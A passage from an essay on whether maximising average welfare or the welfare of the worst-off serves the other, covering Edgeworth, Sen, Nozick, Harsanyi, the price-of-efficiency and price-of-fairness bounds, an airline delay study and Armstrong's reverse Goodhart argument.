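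Margitic and Ravallion treat the poorest fifth of each country as the candidates, which probably makes the floor look more responsive, because the cut-off rises with living standards. They find that countries with 1 per cent higher average income have a floor about 0.8 per cent higher before transfers and 0.9 per cent higher after them, but each extra dollar of average income comes with only about 11 cents more at the floor before transfers and 19 cents more after them. They also find that countries that spend more on social protection tend to get a larger share of that spending to the poorest fifth, but not to the very poorest.

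In *Is Economic Growth Good for the Poor?*, Foster and Székely (2008) used the equally-distributed equivalent of incomes, which gives extra weight to low ones. They found that its response to growth in the ordinary average was not significantly different from zero, in sharp contrast to the coefficient of 1 for the poorest fifth. However, this measure depends heavily on the lowest recorded incomes, where errors matter most.

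All these studies share two further limits. Household surveys usually cover people in ordinary dwellings, so they tend to miss people who are homeless or in prison, and the worst-off person could easily be one of them. The studies also measure income or consumption rather than welfare. If welfare is the logarithm of income, equal percentage growth raises everyone's welfare by the same amount, but if every dollar adds the same amount of welfare, a person on $20 a day gains ten times as much from 10 per cent growth as a person on $2. So even with a coefficient of exactly 1, the welfare gap between rich and poor could stay constant or keep widening.

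### Extrapolating from a correlation

Even if average and minimum welfare are highly correlated, we shouldn't expect the outcome with the highest average to also have the highest minimum. Lewis (2014) explains why in *Why the tails come apart*. The points on a scatter plot of two correlated quantities typically form an ellipse, which is narrower when the correlation is stronger. Because the ellipse has no sharp corner, the point furthest to the right is not the highest point. For example, height helps in basketball, but Lewis notes that thousands of American men are taller than the average professional player and don't play professionally.

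This effect is fairly small. Suppose that average and minimum welfare are jointly normal across possible outcomes, with a correlation of 0.9, and that the council chooses an outcome whose average is 5 standard deviations above its usual level. The expected minimum is then 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 standard deviations above its own usual level. The actual minimum would vary around that with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.44, so it would almost certainly be very high. If this were the only problem, maximising the average would be a very good way to help the worst-off.

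But the calculation assumes that the same joint pattern continues 5 standard deviations out, where the council has no observations. If the records for the three-group society above contain only the first five rows of the table, the correlation between average and minimum is 0.97. An average of 9 is about 4.6 standard deviations above the mean of those records, and a straight line fitted to them predicts a minimum of 6.3, about 4.5 standard deviations above the mean minimum. The true minimum is 1, almost 10 standard deviations below it. Chance didn't cause this error, and a larger sample from the same range would have made the council more confident in the wrong prediction.

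The growth data have the same limit. Across the 299 periods, average income grew by 1.4 per cent a year, with a standard deviation of 4.7 percentage points. Growth 5 standard deviations above the mean would be about 25 per cent a year, which would more than triple average income in five years. A regression on ordinary economies is weak evidence about who would gain in an economy growing that fast.

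The council can extrapolate more safely if it knows why the average and the minimum have moved together and can check that the cause will still operate. If the worst-off have gained because the water everyone drinks became cleaner, they should gain again from a plan that cleans it further. If they have gained through wages, the council has to check whether its plan still needs unskilled workers.

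## What maximising the average does to the worst-off

Suppose the council can measure everyone's welfare perfectly and chooses whichever outcome has the highest average. Only the distribution gap remains. How much that gap harms the worst-off depends on the feasible set, and especially on whether people gain less from extra resources the more they already have.

### Two people sharing a resource

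Two people share R units of a resource such as food or money, and the first gets twice as much welfare as the second from the same amount. Suppose first that x units give the first person a welfare of 2x and the second a welfare of x. Each unit adds 2 to total welfare if it goes to the first person and 1 if it goes to the second. Average welfare is therefore highest when the first person gets everything, which leaves the second with a welfare of 0 however large R is.

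Now suppose that x units give them 2√x and √x instead. The first person still gets twice as much from any given amount, but each extra unit is worth less than the one before. The average is highest when the next sliver of the resource would be worth the same to both. The slopes of the two functions are 1/√x and 1/(2√x), so

1/√x₁ = 1/(2√x₂), which gives x₁ = 4x₂

The first person gets four fifths of the resource and the second gets one fifth, whatever the size of R. Their welfare levels are 2√(4R/5) and √(R/5), and both grow without limit as R grows. The table compares this division with two others for R = 10.

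| Division of 10 units | Levels if welfare is 2x and x | Levels if welfare is 2√x and √x |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 10 and 5 | 4.5 and 2.2 |
| Highest average | 20 and 0 | 5.7 and 1.4 |
| Highest minimum | 6.7 and 6.7 | 2.8 and 2.8 |

In both columns, moving from equal shares to the highest average lowers the minimum. More resources can make up for this only in the second column, where the second person is back to 2.2 once R reaches 25. So the average and the minimum can both rise as a society gets richer, even though the minimum would be higher at every stage with equal shares.

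Between these two cases, the second person's welfare depends largely on how quickly returns diminish. If the functions are 2x^0.9 and x^0.9, which are almost straight lines, maximising the average gives the first person 1,024 times as much of the resource as the second. With 10 units to share, the second person's welfare is about 0.016, compared with 4.3 under equal shares. It still grows without limit as the resource increases, but very slowly.

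Diminishing returns don't always help the second person. Suppose the first person's welfare is 2x + √x and the second's is log(1 + x). Both have diminishing returns, but an extra unit is always worth more than 2 to the first person and never more than 1 to the second, so the second gets nothing. An upper limit on what the first person can use does help the second. If the first person's welfare is 2x up to 3 units and doesn't rise after that, and the second's is x, the second person gets the other 7 of the 10 units and ends up slightly better off, with a welfare of 7 against 6.

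Maximising the average can leave the minimum lower than it could be even when both people benefit equally from the same resources. Suppose each gets welfare √x from x units, but the first person starts with all 10 units and half of anything he gives up is lost on the way to the second. The average is highest when they have about 6.7 and 1.7 units, another 4 to 1 split. The second person's welfare is then 1.3. It would be 1.8 if they ended up with equal amounts.

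### Edgeworth and the case for equality

The classical argument that maximising total welfare favours equality assumes that people get the same welfare from the same resources. If two people each get √x welfare from x units, and one has 8 units while the other has 2, their total welfare is 4.24. With 5 units each it is 4.47, because the 3 units transferred are worth more to the person who has less. When everyone has the same diminishing returns and the amount to share is fixed, an equal division gives both the highest average and the highest minimum.

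The economist Arthur Pigou makes this argument in *The Economics of Welfare*, concluding that moving income from a relatively rich man to a relatively poor man "of similar temperament" must increase total satisfaction. The argument depends on the two men having similar temperaments, and modern economists often rely on a similar assumption. Fleurbaey and Maniquet (2018), in *Optimal Income Taxation Theory and Principles of Fairness*, note that most optimal taxation theory assumes people have identical preferences, which they consider unrealistic. They add that there is no generally accepted way to put different people's utilities on one scale.

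Francis Ysidro Edgeworth had already worked out what happens without that assumption in *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879). He says one person has a greater capacity for happiness than another if she gets more pleasure both from the same means and from the same addition to them. He then imagines that everyone has enough means to reach the zero point of happiness, and that the rest is handed out in small increments. The first increment goes to someone with the highest capacity. The next goes to someone else with the same capacity, since the first person would now gain less from it. Eventually the most capable have so much that the next increment would do more good for people of slightly lower capacity, who then start to receive some. People with equal capacity end up with equal means, and people with greater capacity end up with more.

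In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), Edgeworth compares the problem to sharing out fuel among engines of different efficiency to get the most energy. He calls one engine more efficient than another if it yields more total energy from the same fuel, and he asks whether more efficient engines should always get more fuel. They should only in some cases, because an engine can have a high total output and still produce little extra energy from the next litre.

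For work, by contrast, Edgeworth concludes that the most capable people should do so much more than others that they suffer more. Suppose two people have to do 3 hours of work between them, and w hours cause a fatigue of w²/2 for the abler worker and w² for the other. Total fatigue is lowest when the abler worker does 2 hours and the other does 1, which gives the abler worker a fatigue of 2 and the other a fatigue of 1. The worst-off person under this objective may therefore be someone who is very good at a hard job.

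Edgeworth also thought that the happiness of the least favoured class might have to give way to that of the higher classes. He held that almost nothing was certain in the abstract except that its members would be kept above the starving point, partly because the pleasures of the most favoured could not weigh much against such privations. He even argued that in a famine the distribution should be equal among people of unequal capacity. This is plausible if people differ mainly in their enjoyment of refined pleasures and suffer hunger in much the same way. But if two people's welfare were 2 log x and log x, where x is the food each receives, having nothing would be infinitely bad for both, and the split that maximises their average welfare would still be 2 to 1, however little food there was.

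Edgeworth's applications show why it matters who judges people's capacity for pleasure. He used supposed differences in that capacity to explain the privileges of high birth, of talent and of men over women, and he suggested giving extra votes to people with more capacity for happiness. *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025) traces these ideas to his attempt to base utilitarianism on evolutionary biology and on psychophysics, the measurement of sensation. Edgeworth acknowledged that some of his applications rested on supposed rather than ascertained differences. The council in this section has perfect measurements, so it can't mistake supposed differences for real ones, but it would still give the most to whoever would gain the most.

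### Sen's objection

Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, calls the equality that follows from identical utility functions "egalitarianism by serendipity". A utilitarian distributes resources so that everyone would gain equally from the next unit. If people are identical, this happens to make everyone's total welfare equal too, but it may not if they differ.

Sen's example has the same structure as the two-person case above. A disabled person gets half as much utility from any level of income as a "pleasure-wizard" does. A utilitarian dividing a fixed income between them would give the disabled person less. She would then be worse off both because she gets less utility from any given income and because she has less income.

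He notes that a person with lower welfare at every income does not always gain less from extra income, and often gains more. Suppose the first person's welfare is √x + 5 and the second's is 2√x, where x is income, perhaps because the second has a disability and money buys equipment that helps her a great deal. With 5 units of income each, their welfare is 7.2 and 4.5. Maximising the average helps the second person, who is worse off, because it gives her 8 of the 10 units, which raises her welfare to 5.7 and lowers the first person's to 6.4. It harms the worse-off person when she also gains less from the next unit.

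John Harsanyi defended utilitarianism by arguing that only it avoids unfair discrimination between people's equally urgent needs, because it counts an equal gain equally whoever gets it. If the pleasure-wizard would gain more from the next unit, giving it to the disabled person means treating his larger gain as less important than her smaller one. Sen answered that equal treatment could also apply to how people's lives go overall. The two interpretations recommend different divisions only when people differ.

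A utilitarian could also define units of utility so that a gain to the disabled person counts for more, and then maximise the total. Sen thinks this avoids the objection only by leaving utilitarianism with very little content, because utility would then record the moral importance already assigned to each gain rather than how much anyone benefits.

Sen points out that any view that gives some weight to a person's overall disadvantage, as well as to the size of gains, departs from utilitarianism, even if it doesn't put the worst-off first. In the square-root example, moving from the highest average to equal shares lowers the average by about 5 per cent and raises the minimum by 58 per cent. Many people who reject maximin would accept that change.

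### Utility monsters

Robert Nozick gives an extreme version of the same problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In a passage reprinted as *Constraints and Animals*, he imagines "utility monsters", which gain far more from any sacrifice by others than those others lose. Maximising total utility would then seem to require sacrificing all of us to the monsters. Nozick finds this unacceptable and counts it against utilitarian theory.

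The monster must gain more from *any* sacrifice than the other person loses, however much it already has. This is a strong assumption, and it usually fails when returns diminish. Suppose x units of a resource give a monster a welfare of 1,000√x and an ordinary person √x. The average is then highest when the monster has a million times as much of the resource. This is dreadful for the ordinary person, who reaches a welfare of 1 only when the pair has just over a million units, but his welfare still grows as the total does. Edgeworth's remark about privation gives a practical reason to doubt that real people are monsters to one another, since it is hard to believe that luxuries could bring anyone enough pleasure to outweigh another person's starvation.

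Without diminishing returns, however, one person can end up with everything without being a utility monster. Suppose that person gets 1.01x welfare from an amount x of resources, and everyone else gets x. The average is highest when that person has all the resources, so a difference of 1 per cent, too small to notice in daily life, is enough to leave everyone else with nothing.

Nozick also applies the idea to animals. If people always gained more from sacrificing an animal than the animal lost, maximising the total happiness of all living beings would almost always require sacrificing the animal. He thinks this would make animals too subordinate to people, and concludes that utilitarianism is inadequate even for animals.

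### How far the minimum can fall

These examples don't tell a council how much the worst-off might lose in general. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, found the worst case for every level of inequality aversion α above 0. They call the loss the price of efficiency:

price of efficiency = (best achievable minimum − minimum under the chosen objective) / best achievable minimum

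In the village with the port and the clinic, the best achievable minimum is 4, but a council that maximises the average gets a minimum of 1. The price of efficiency, meaning the share of the best achievable minimum that is lost, is therefore 75 per cent. In the two-person example, it is 100 per cent when the welfare functions are 2x and x, and 50 per cent when they are 2√x and √x.

They judge fairness by the minimum because common measures of inequality can favour an outcome in which the worst-off person has less. For example, the welfare levels (0.45, 0.55, 0.72) have a smaller standard deviation and a smaller gap between top and bottom than (0.5, 0.5, 0.8), but a lower minimum.

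The theorem assumes that welfare is never negative and that the feasible set is closed and bounded, which roughly means that resources are limited. The set must also be convex, so that any mixture of two feasible outcomes is feasible too. Finally, everyone must have the same highest achievable welfare, meaning the level they could reach if the council cared only about them. Under these conditions, a council that maximises the social welfare function with inequality aversion α gives the worst-off person at least the following share of the best achievable minimum:

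the smallest value of [(n−1)x + x^(1−α)] / [n−1 + x^(1−α)] for x between ξ and 1

Here n is the number of people and ξ is the number between 0 and 1 that satisfies ξ + (n−1)ξ^α = 1. To derive the formula, suppose the chosen outcome has n−1 people at 1 and one person at x. The objective puts a weight of 1 on a small gain to any of the others and x^(−α) on a small gain to the worst-off. If the feasible set contains every outcome in which nobody is above 1 and the sum with these weights is no higher than in the chosen outcome, then the highest level that everyone can share is [n−1 + x^(1−α)] / [n−1 + x^(−α)]. Dividing x by that level gives the formula. x can't be below ξ, because then the worst-off person couldn't reach 1 even with all the resources.

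For α up to 2, the smallest value is at x = ξ and the guaranteed share simplifies to ξ(2 − ξ). At α = 1, ξ is 1/n, so the share is (2n−1)/n², which is 75 per cent for two people, 36 per cent for five and about 2 per cent for a hundred. In a large population, ξ is close to n^(−1/α), so the guaranteed share shrinks at that rate. The highest possible price of efficiency is therefore 1 minus a term of order n^(−1/α).

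With a million people, the worst-off person is guaranteed only 0.2 per cent of the best achievable minimum at α = 2, and 0.0002 per cent at α = 1. As α approaches 0, the exponent −1/α goes to minus infinity and the guaranteed share goes to 0 for any number of people, so a council that maximises the average guarantees the worst-off person nothing.

Bertsimas and colleagues construct cases that reach the bound, so it is tight. In these cases everyone shares one resource, and one person needs more of it than the others for the same gain. A similar case shows why the guarantee disappears. Suppose five villagers are ill, each with a welfare of 0, and the council has four doses of medicine. Four of the villagers need one dose each to reach full health, which counts as 1, while the fifth needs all four. A partial treatment does a proportionate amount of good.

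| Inequality aversion | Each of the other four | Worst-off villager | Total | Price of efficiency | Highest possible price for five people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 (average) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 | 100% | 100% |
| α = 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 3.82 | 88% | 89% |
| α = 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 3.40 | 60% | 64% |
| α = 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 3.00 | 33% | 37% |
| α → ∞ (minimum) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 0% | 0% |

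This example is an ordinary one, yet it comes close to the worst case at every level of α. Hospitals often have patients who need far more care than others to get the same benefit, and a hospital that maximised total health would treat them last.

Two of the assumptions are questionable. Real choices are often not convex. For example, a village may be able to build a port or a clinic but not half of each. A council could restore convexity by drawing lots, but the figures would then be expected welfare. A villager with an even chance of 0 or 1 would count as having 0.5, although she might end up at 0.

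The other is the assumption that everyone has the same highest achievable welfare. The two-person example doesn't satisfy it, because the first person could reach twice the level of the second. Bertsimas and colleagues note that analysts commonly rescale utilities to make the highest levels equal. Halving the first person's figures makes them identical to the second person's, and in the square-root case, maximising the average then gives the two people equal shares. The rescaling removes the difference that worried Sen. It may be a reasonable policy, but a council that adopts it is no longer maximising average welfare as originally measured.

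### Delayed flights

Bertsimas and colleagues also tested their ideas on air traffic. When bad weather reduces the capacity of American airspace, the Federal Aviation Administration has to decide which flights to delay. At the time of the study, it prioritised flights according to the original schedule. Researchers had proposed schedules that would cut total delay by close to 10 per cent, but the agency had adopted none of them, partly because they didn't address how the airlines would share the gains.

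The study used historical data on around 4,000 flights a day by four airlines at 54 airports. A computer model computed new schedules for two days of severe weather, counting each minute of delay in the air as 1.5 minutes on the ground. An airline's utility was the number of minutes of delay it saved compared with the existing policy. These are the results for 13 May 2005.

| | Delay under existing policy | Saved with highest total | Saved at α = 0.5 | Saved at α = 1 | Saved at α = 2 | Saved with highest minimum |
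|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline 1 | 13,985 | 0 | 802.5 | 892.5 | 930 | 967.5 |
| Airline 2 | 7,182 | 990 | 862.5 | 922.5 | 945 | 967.5 |
| Airline 3 | 15,239 | 990 | 862.5 | 922.5 | 945 | 967.5 |
| Airline 4 | 10,415 | 2,250 | 1,492.5 | 1,215 | 1,087.5 | 967.5 |
| Total | 46,821 | 4,230 | 4,020 | 3,952.5 | 3,907.5 | 3,870 |

On 13 May, the schedule with the highest total savings saved 9 per cent of all delay and did nothing for Airline 1. On 27 July 2006, two of the four airlines gained nothing. The price of efficiency was thus 100 per cent on both days, although the schedule that was best for the least favoured airline saved almost as much in total. On 13 May, choosing the highest total over that schedule saved another 360 minutes, less than 1 per cent of the day's delay, but Airline 1 lost all of the 967.5 minutes it could have saved. Bertsimas and colleagues call the loss in total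 savings from choosing a fairer schedule the price of fairness.

A little inequality aversion greatly reduced the price of efficiency. On 13 May, the price was about 17, 8 and 4 per cent at α = 0.5, 1 and 2. The theorem applies because the maximum possible saving was nearly the same for all four airlines, and it allows prices of up to 83, 56 and 32 per cent. The actual price was therefore far below the worst case at these values of α, but equal to it at α = 0.

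The airlines are only a loose analogy for people. The study measures savings, so an airline that saved nothing was no worse off than before, and the airline that saved least wasn't necessarily the one with the most delay. On 27 July, one of the two airlines that saved nothing already had the least delay of the four. The totals also show little about individual passengers, some of whom could have fared badly on an airline that did well overall.

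Bertsimas and colleagues then repeated the calculation, multiplying each minute of delay by the number of passengers on the flight. Airlines 3 and 4 carried about 1.6 times as many passengers per flight as the other two, so a minute saved on one of their flights typically counted 1.6 times as much. On both days, the schedule with the highest total gave all the savings to Airlines 3 and 4.

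## What maximising the minimum does to the average

On 13 May 2005, the schedule that was best for the least favoured airline saved 8.5 per cent less delay than the schedule with the highest total. On those figures, putting the worst-off first seems to reduce the total only slightly. Stuart Armstrong has suggested that if someone who cares about average welfare maximises the minimum instead, the average may rise even faster than the minimum.

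### Armstrong's argument

In *The reverse Goodhart problem*, Armstrong writes V for the true objective and U for a proxy that roughly equals it in the ordinary range. He then separates two claims that both go by the name of Goodhart's law:

1. Maximising U raises V by less than maximising V would.
2. As someone maximises U harder, V starts to rise more slowly than U and eventually falls.

The first holds for almost any proxy, since nothing raises V more than maximising V does. The second is an empirical claim and could be false. To show this, Armstrong constructs another objective, V′ = 2U − V. V′ is about equal to U wherever V is, so U looks like an equally good proxy for both. Elsewhere, V′ exceeds U by as much as V falls short of it.

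His earlier post, *All I know is Goodhart*, gives the example of a factory that should make nails but counts straight pieces of metal. The following figures are invented to illustrate the construction.

| Pieces of metal (U) | True nails (V) | Mirror objective (V′ = 2U − V) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 300 | 250 | 350 |
| 400 | 250 | 550 |
| 500 | 150 | 850 |

Between the last two rows, the proxy rises by 100 and the number of nails falls by 100, but the mirror objective (twice the metal minus the nails) rises by 300. Armstrong concedes that this is an odd objective to have, but he argues that the first two rows fit both objectives equally well, so anyone who expects the proxy to fail must be relying on further knowledge of what people want.

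That knowledge could be useful to an AI system. Suppose the system knows that its proxy differs from the true objective but thinks errors in either direction are equally likely. The errors cancel in expectation, so it maximises the proxy. If it also knows that maximising the proxy would leave people worse off than some default policy, it can discard candidates for the true objective such as the mirror objective, and it will no longer just maximise the proxy. One commenter objected that this rules out very little, because the system may find a different policy that scores nearly as well on the proxy and does just as much harm.

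Another commenter called the mirror objective a cheat because U is part of its definition, so the two stay correlated by construction. The commenter argued that Goodhart's law is a warning to people who choose a proxy because it has tracked their goal so far, and that it doesn't apply to someone who fixes the proxy first and then writes a goal around it. A third commenter compared writing the goal this way to drawing the bullseye after the shot.

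In Armstrong's more natural example, V is total or average welfare and U is "do the best for the worst off". He thinks reverse Goodhart behaviour appears whenever U is a more conservative version of V, such as its logarithm. U must first be on a scale that matches V in the ordinary range. If V is usually about 5, U = 5 + 5 log(V/5) does this. When V is 5.5, U is almost the same, at 5.48, but when V is 50, U is only 16.5.

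A commenter replied that someone who maximises V, log V or e^V will choose the same outcome, at least if the outcomes are certain. This is a strong objection. V grows faster than log V and slower than e^V, but nothing in the world differs between the two cases. Which of the three is maximised does matter under uncertainty. Given a choice between a certain 5 and an even chance of 1 or 16, someone who maximises the expected value of V takes the gamble, which is worth 8.5 on average, while someone who maximises the expected logarithm takes the 5.

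The minimum, however, is not a rescaled average. Two outcomes can have the same average but different minimums, so maximising one can lead to a different choice from maximising the other. The objection therefore doesn't apply to Armstrong's example, but neither does his general claim about logarithms. How maximising the minimum affects the average depends on which outcomes are feasible.

Maximising the minimum sometimes does what Armstrong expects. In the three-group society that illustrated chain connection, everyone starts at 4 and the minimum is highest when the groups are at 8, 6 and 5. This raises the minimum by 1 and the average by 2.33. But in the village, the clinic raises the minimum by 2 and the average by only 0.4. If the council uses the minimum plus 3 as its proxy, which equalled the average in every past harvest, the clinic raises the proxy from 5 to 7 but the average only from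 5 to 5.4.

### Byrnes's repair

In his reply, Steven Byrnes tried to restate Goodhart's law so that constructions like the mirror objective no longer count against it. His version has four steps:

- We should expect two quantities to be uncorrelated unless there is a good reason for a correlation.
- A powerful optimiser that maximises U will, by default, go far outside the ordinary range.
- A correlation inside that range is not in itself a good reason to expect one far outside it.
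- So by default the correlation breaks, and V falls back towards its mean.

GDP and human flourishing fit all four steps, but GDP and its logarithm don't, because they rise together in any possible world. The mass of an object and its number of protons and neutrons are an intermediate case. Their correlation comes from basic physics and holds so widely that even a strong optimiser may never leave the range where it applies, although one strong enough to make a black hole would leave it.

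Byrnes's last example pairs the welfare of the worst-off person with average welfare. If the minimum goes to infinity, the average must too, so he sees a sound reason to question the default for this pair, but he says a more detailed analysis has to settle the matter.

A comment on *All I know is Goodhart* describes a mechanism that such an analysis should include. Suppose someone's true objective is x + 2y, but y has always been 10, so she never noticed that it mattered and uses x as her proxy. Both x and y draw on a shared pool of 20 units. Raising x from 2 to 10 uses up the idle units, and the true objective rises from 22 to 30. Raising x further to 20 takes all 10 units from y, and the true objective falls to 20, below its starting value.

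### One person who is hard to help

The worst-off person and everyone else often draw on a shared pool too. Suppose ten people share 100 units of a resource. Nine of them gain 1 in welfare from each unit. The tenth has an illness that treatment barely relieves, and she gains only 0.01. At first the nine have 10 units each and the other 10 units are unused, so the average is 9 and the minimum is 0. Giving her the unused units raises the minimum to 0.1 and the average to 9.01, so the two rise together until the resource is split equally.

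A council that maximises the minimum goes further and takes units from the nine until all ten people have the same welfare, w. The nine then use 9w units in total and the tenth person uses 100w, so 109w = 100 and w is about 0.92. The tenth person receives almost 92 of the 100 units.

| Objective | Units for the tenth person | Welfare of each of the nine | Minimum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
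| Highest average (α = 0) | 0 | 11.11 | 0 | 10.00 |
| α = 1, an equal split | 10 | 10.00 | 0.10 | 9.01 |
| α = 2 | 52.6 | 5.26 | 0.53 | 4.79 |
| Highest minimum (α → ∞) | 91.7 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Compared with the equal split, maximin makes the minimum nine times as high and cuts the average by nine tenths. Each of the nine loses about 9.1 so that the tenth can gain 0.8.

Past data might not reveal that maximising the minimum can lower the average. If the council has always split the resource equally and only the amount has varied, the average has always been 90.1 times the minimum. Multiplying the minimum by 90.1, as Armstrong's rescaling requires, therefore gives a proxy that has always equalled the average. Under maximin, this proxy rises from 9.01 to 82.7 while the average falls to 0.92.

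So Armstrong's example can have a severe ordinary Goodhart problem. Maximising the welfare of the worst-off is not always a reverse Goodhart proxy for average welfare. His more modest claim still holds, since the second sense of Goodhart's law is not a tautology and is false in the three-group society.

The inequality Byrnes relied on also holds here, but it helps little. The average can't drop below the minimum, but it can fall to the minimum, and maximin makes the two equal. The inequality doesn't guarantee a recovery until the minimum passes the old average of 9.01. If the council keeps the same proportions and has R units to share, everyone's welfare is R/109, which reaches 9.01 when R is about 982. Resources would have to grow almost tenfold for the average to recover, and an equal split of those resources would give an average of 88.5. What happens as the minimum goes to infinity matters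 little to a council whose resources will never grow that much.

Another commenter on *The reverse Goodhart problem* came closer to the truth. He considered an objective that is 90 per cent doing the best for the worst-off and 10 per cent "attainable utility preservation", a method for limiting an AI system's side effects. He expected average welfare to fall as the weight on the worst-off rose to 100 per cent. He gave no argument, but something similar happens among the ten people if the rest of the objective is average welfare. Moving a unit to the tenth person raises the minimum by 0.01 and lowers the average by 0.099. With 90 per cent of the weight on the minimum, the move still lowers the objective, so the council gives her nothing. Once the weight passes about 90.8 per cent, the council switches to the maximin division, and the average drops from 10 to 0.92 in one step.

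The less the tenth person gains from each unit, the more maximin lowers the average. If she gained 0.0001 instead of 0.01, everyone would end up at about 0.01. But if she gained nothing, the minimum would be 0 under every division, and leximin would give all the units to the other nine. Maximin therefore requires the largest sacrifice from the others when the units barely help her and none when they don't help her at all, which is hard to defend as a response to her need.

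Diminishing returns don't protect the average when a council maximises the minimum, though they often protect the worst-off when it maximises the average. If the nine get welfare of √x from x units and the tenth gets 0.01√x, moving from an equal split to maximin cuts the average from 2.85 to 0.10, a fall of more than 96 per cent, because the tenth also needs ever more units for the same gain. A limit on what she can use protects the average better. If returns are constant but treatment stops working after 20 units, she reaches 0.2, leximin shares the other 80 units among the nine, and the average is 8.02.

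### The price of fairness

The ten people were chosen to make maximin look bad. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, in *The Price of Fairness*, worked out how bad it can be in general. They define

price of fairness = (highest total − total under the fairer objective) / highest total

With a fixed population, this is also the share of the highest possible average that the council gives up. Under the assumptions behind the price of efficiency, which include a convex feasible set and the same highest achievable welfare for everyone, the price of maximin, with ties broken as in leximin, is at most

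1 − 4n/(n+1)²

where n is the number of people.

We scale welfare so that each person's highest achievable level is 1, and let φ be the highest level that all n people can reach at once. The total under maximin is then at least nφ. Because the feasible set is convex, we can give people weights that add up to 1 so that no feasible outcome has a weighted sum of welfare above φ. Each person has welfare 1 in some feasible outcome, so nobody's weight exceeds φ.

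The total is highest when the council brings people with small weights up to 1 until their weights add up to φ. The other people's weights add up to 1 − φ, and each is at most φ, so at least (1 − φ)/φ people must be left out. The highest total is therefore at most n + 1 − 1/φ. Maximising the minimum gives a total of nφ, which is at least nφ/(n + 1 − 1/φ) of the highest total. This fraction is smallest when φ = 2/(n+1), where it equals 4n/(n+1)².

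The table also gives the limit for α = 1, which Bertsimas and colleagues derived. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (Cao, Ding and Granot, 2023) made it exact for every n.

| Number of people | Highest possible price of maximin | Highest possible price at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 6.7% |
| 4 | 36% | 25% |
| 10 | 67% | 47% |
| 100 | 96% | 81% |
| 1 million | 99.9996% | 99.8% |

The theorem's limit on the loss is reassuring for small groups. It was about 36 per cent for the four airlines, whose actual loss from maximin on 13 May was only 8.5 per cent. For a whole country, the limit is close to 100 per cent.

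A simple data network reaches the limit. It has three links in a row, each able to carry 1 unit of traffic. Three users each need a different link, and two others need all three. The total is highest when the first three users get 1 each and the other two get nothing. Maximin gives all five users one third, so the total falls from 3 to 1.67, a loss of 44 per cent. The two long-distance users resemble the tenth person, because each unit they receive takes capacity from three other people.

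Without convexity, maximin can lose nearly all of the total welfare, even with only two people. Bertsimas and colleagues consider a resource that is worth 1 to either person if they get all of it, but very little to each if they split it. If each half is worth 0.01, maximin splits the resource and loses 98 per cent of the total.

The ten people satisfy convexity but not the condition of equal maximums, since each of the nine could reach 100 with all the resources and the tenth could reach only 1. Maximin lowers their total by 91 per cent from the highest possible, well above the 67 per cent loss in the table. Cao and colleagues proved that, across all sets with unequal maximums, the loss can come arbitrarily close to 1 − 1/n, or 90 per cent for ten people, but cannot exceed it. The loss approaches this limit when one person could gain far more than everyone else.

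The example of the ten people doesn't contradict this theorem, because the theorem concerns a different kind of maximin. Following Bertsimas and colleagues, Cao and colleagues measure the share of their own maximum that each person achieves, and raise the lowest share as far as possible. With n people, the council can always give each person an expected 1/n of their maximum by drawing lots for who gets their best outcome. The total is therefore at least 1/n of the sum of all the maximums, and no outcome can exceed that sum.

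Among the ten people, this version recommends the equal split, which gives everyone a tenth of what they could have had. The total is then 9.9 per cent lower than the highest possible, a loss far below the limit of about 70 per cent for these maximums. But this version treats someone with a welfare of 0.1 as no worse off than people with 10, so a council that cares about the minimum in the ordinary sense can't use it. For that council, the loss could be arbitrarily close to 100 per cent, even with two people, since one of them may be arbitrarily hard to help.

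Cao and colleagues think that equal maximums are a reasonable assumption when utility figures only represent each person's preferences. They reject the assumption when the units mean something in themselves, such as years of healthy life or minutes of delay.

### Harsanyi's case against maximin

The hard-to-help person is at the centre of a much older dispute. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) imagines a doctor with two patients critically ill with pneumonia and enough antibiotic for one. Patient A is otherwise healthy, while patient B has terminal cancer and would gain a few months from the drug. Harsanyi says that Rawls's difference principle would require giving the drug to B, the less fortunate of the two, although it would do much more good for A. In a second example, a society must choose between teaching higher mathematics to someone with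 an exceptional gift for it and giving remedial training to someone with a severe intellectual disability, who would benefit only slightly.

Maximin favours treating B in the medical example only on the extra assumption that his life would still be the worse of the two after treatment. Whichever patient goes without the drug dies now, so if their lives up to now have been equally good, the minimum is the same either way and leximin favours treating A. Suppose instead that lifetime welfare would be 40 for A and 38 for B if both died today, and the drug would add 40 to A's or 0.5 to B's. Treating B gives a minimum of 38.5 and an average of 39.25. Treating A gives a minimum of 38 and an average of 59. With figures like these, Harsanyi's objection is convincing.

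Rawls replied in 1974, and Harsanyi answered in a postscript. According to Harsanyi, Rawls defended maximin as "a macro not a micro principle", not meant to tell a doctor how to treat patients. Harsanyi found this defence inept, because a government that allocates doctors and hospital beds faces the same choice on behalf of hundreds of thousands of patients. He asked at what number of people the principles of morality were supposed to change.

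This answers the reply as Harsanyi reports it, but Rawls had better defences. His principle ranks shares of primary goods, such as income, rather than welfare. If the 100 units are income, an equal split gives the highest minimum income, and average welfare is 9.01 instead of 0.92. But the tenth person's illness then gives her no claim to a larger share, which many people would find too harsh.

Rawls also compares economic classes rather than individuals, as Shenoy and Martin note. Suppose the tenth person belongs to a class with four of the other nine, and the council judges each class by its average welfare. The council will raise her class's average by helping the other four and giving her nothing, and both classes will reach an average of 10. Judging by classes avoids the lower average that would result from helping the hard-to-help person, but only because it stops counting her as the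 worst-off.

Rawls later defended the difference principle as a form of reciprocity. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, explains that this defence starts from an equal division of income and wealth. Reciprocity in that sense gives little support to maximin in welfare, which leaves nine of the ten people far worse off than under an equal division.

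### Choosing without knowing one's place

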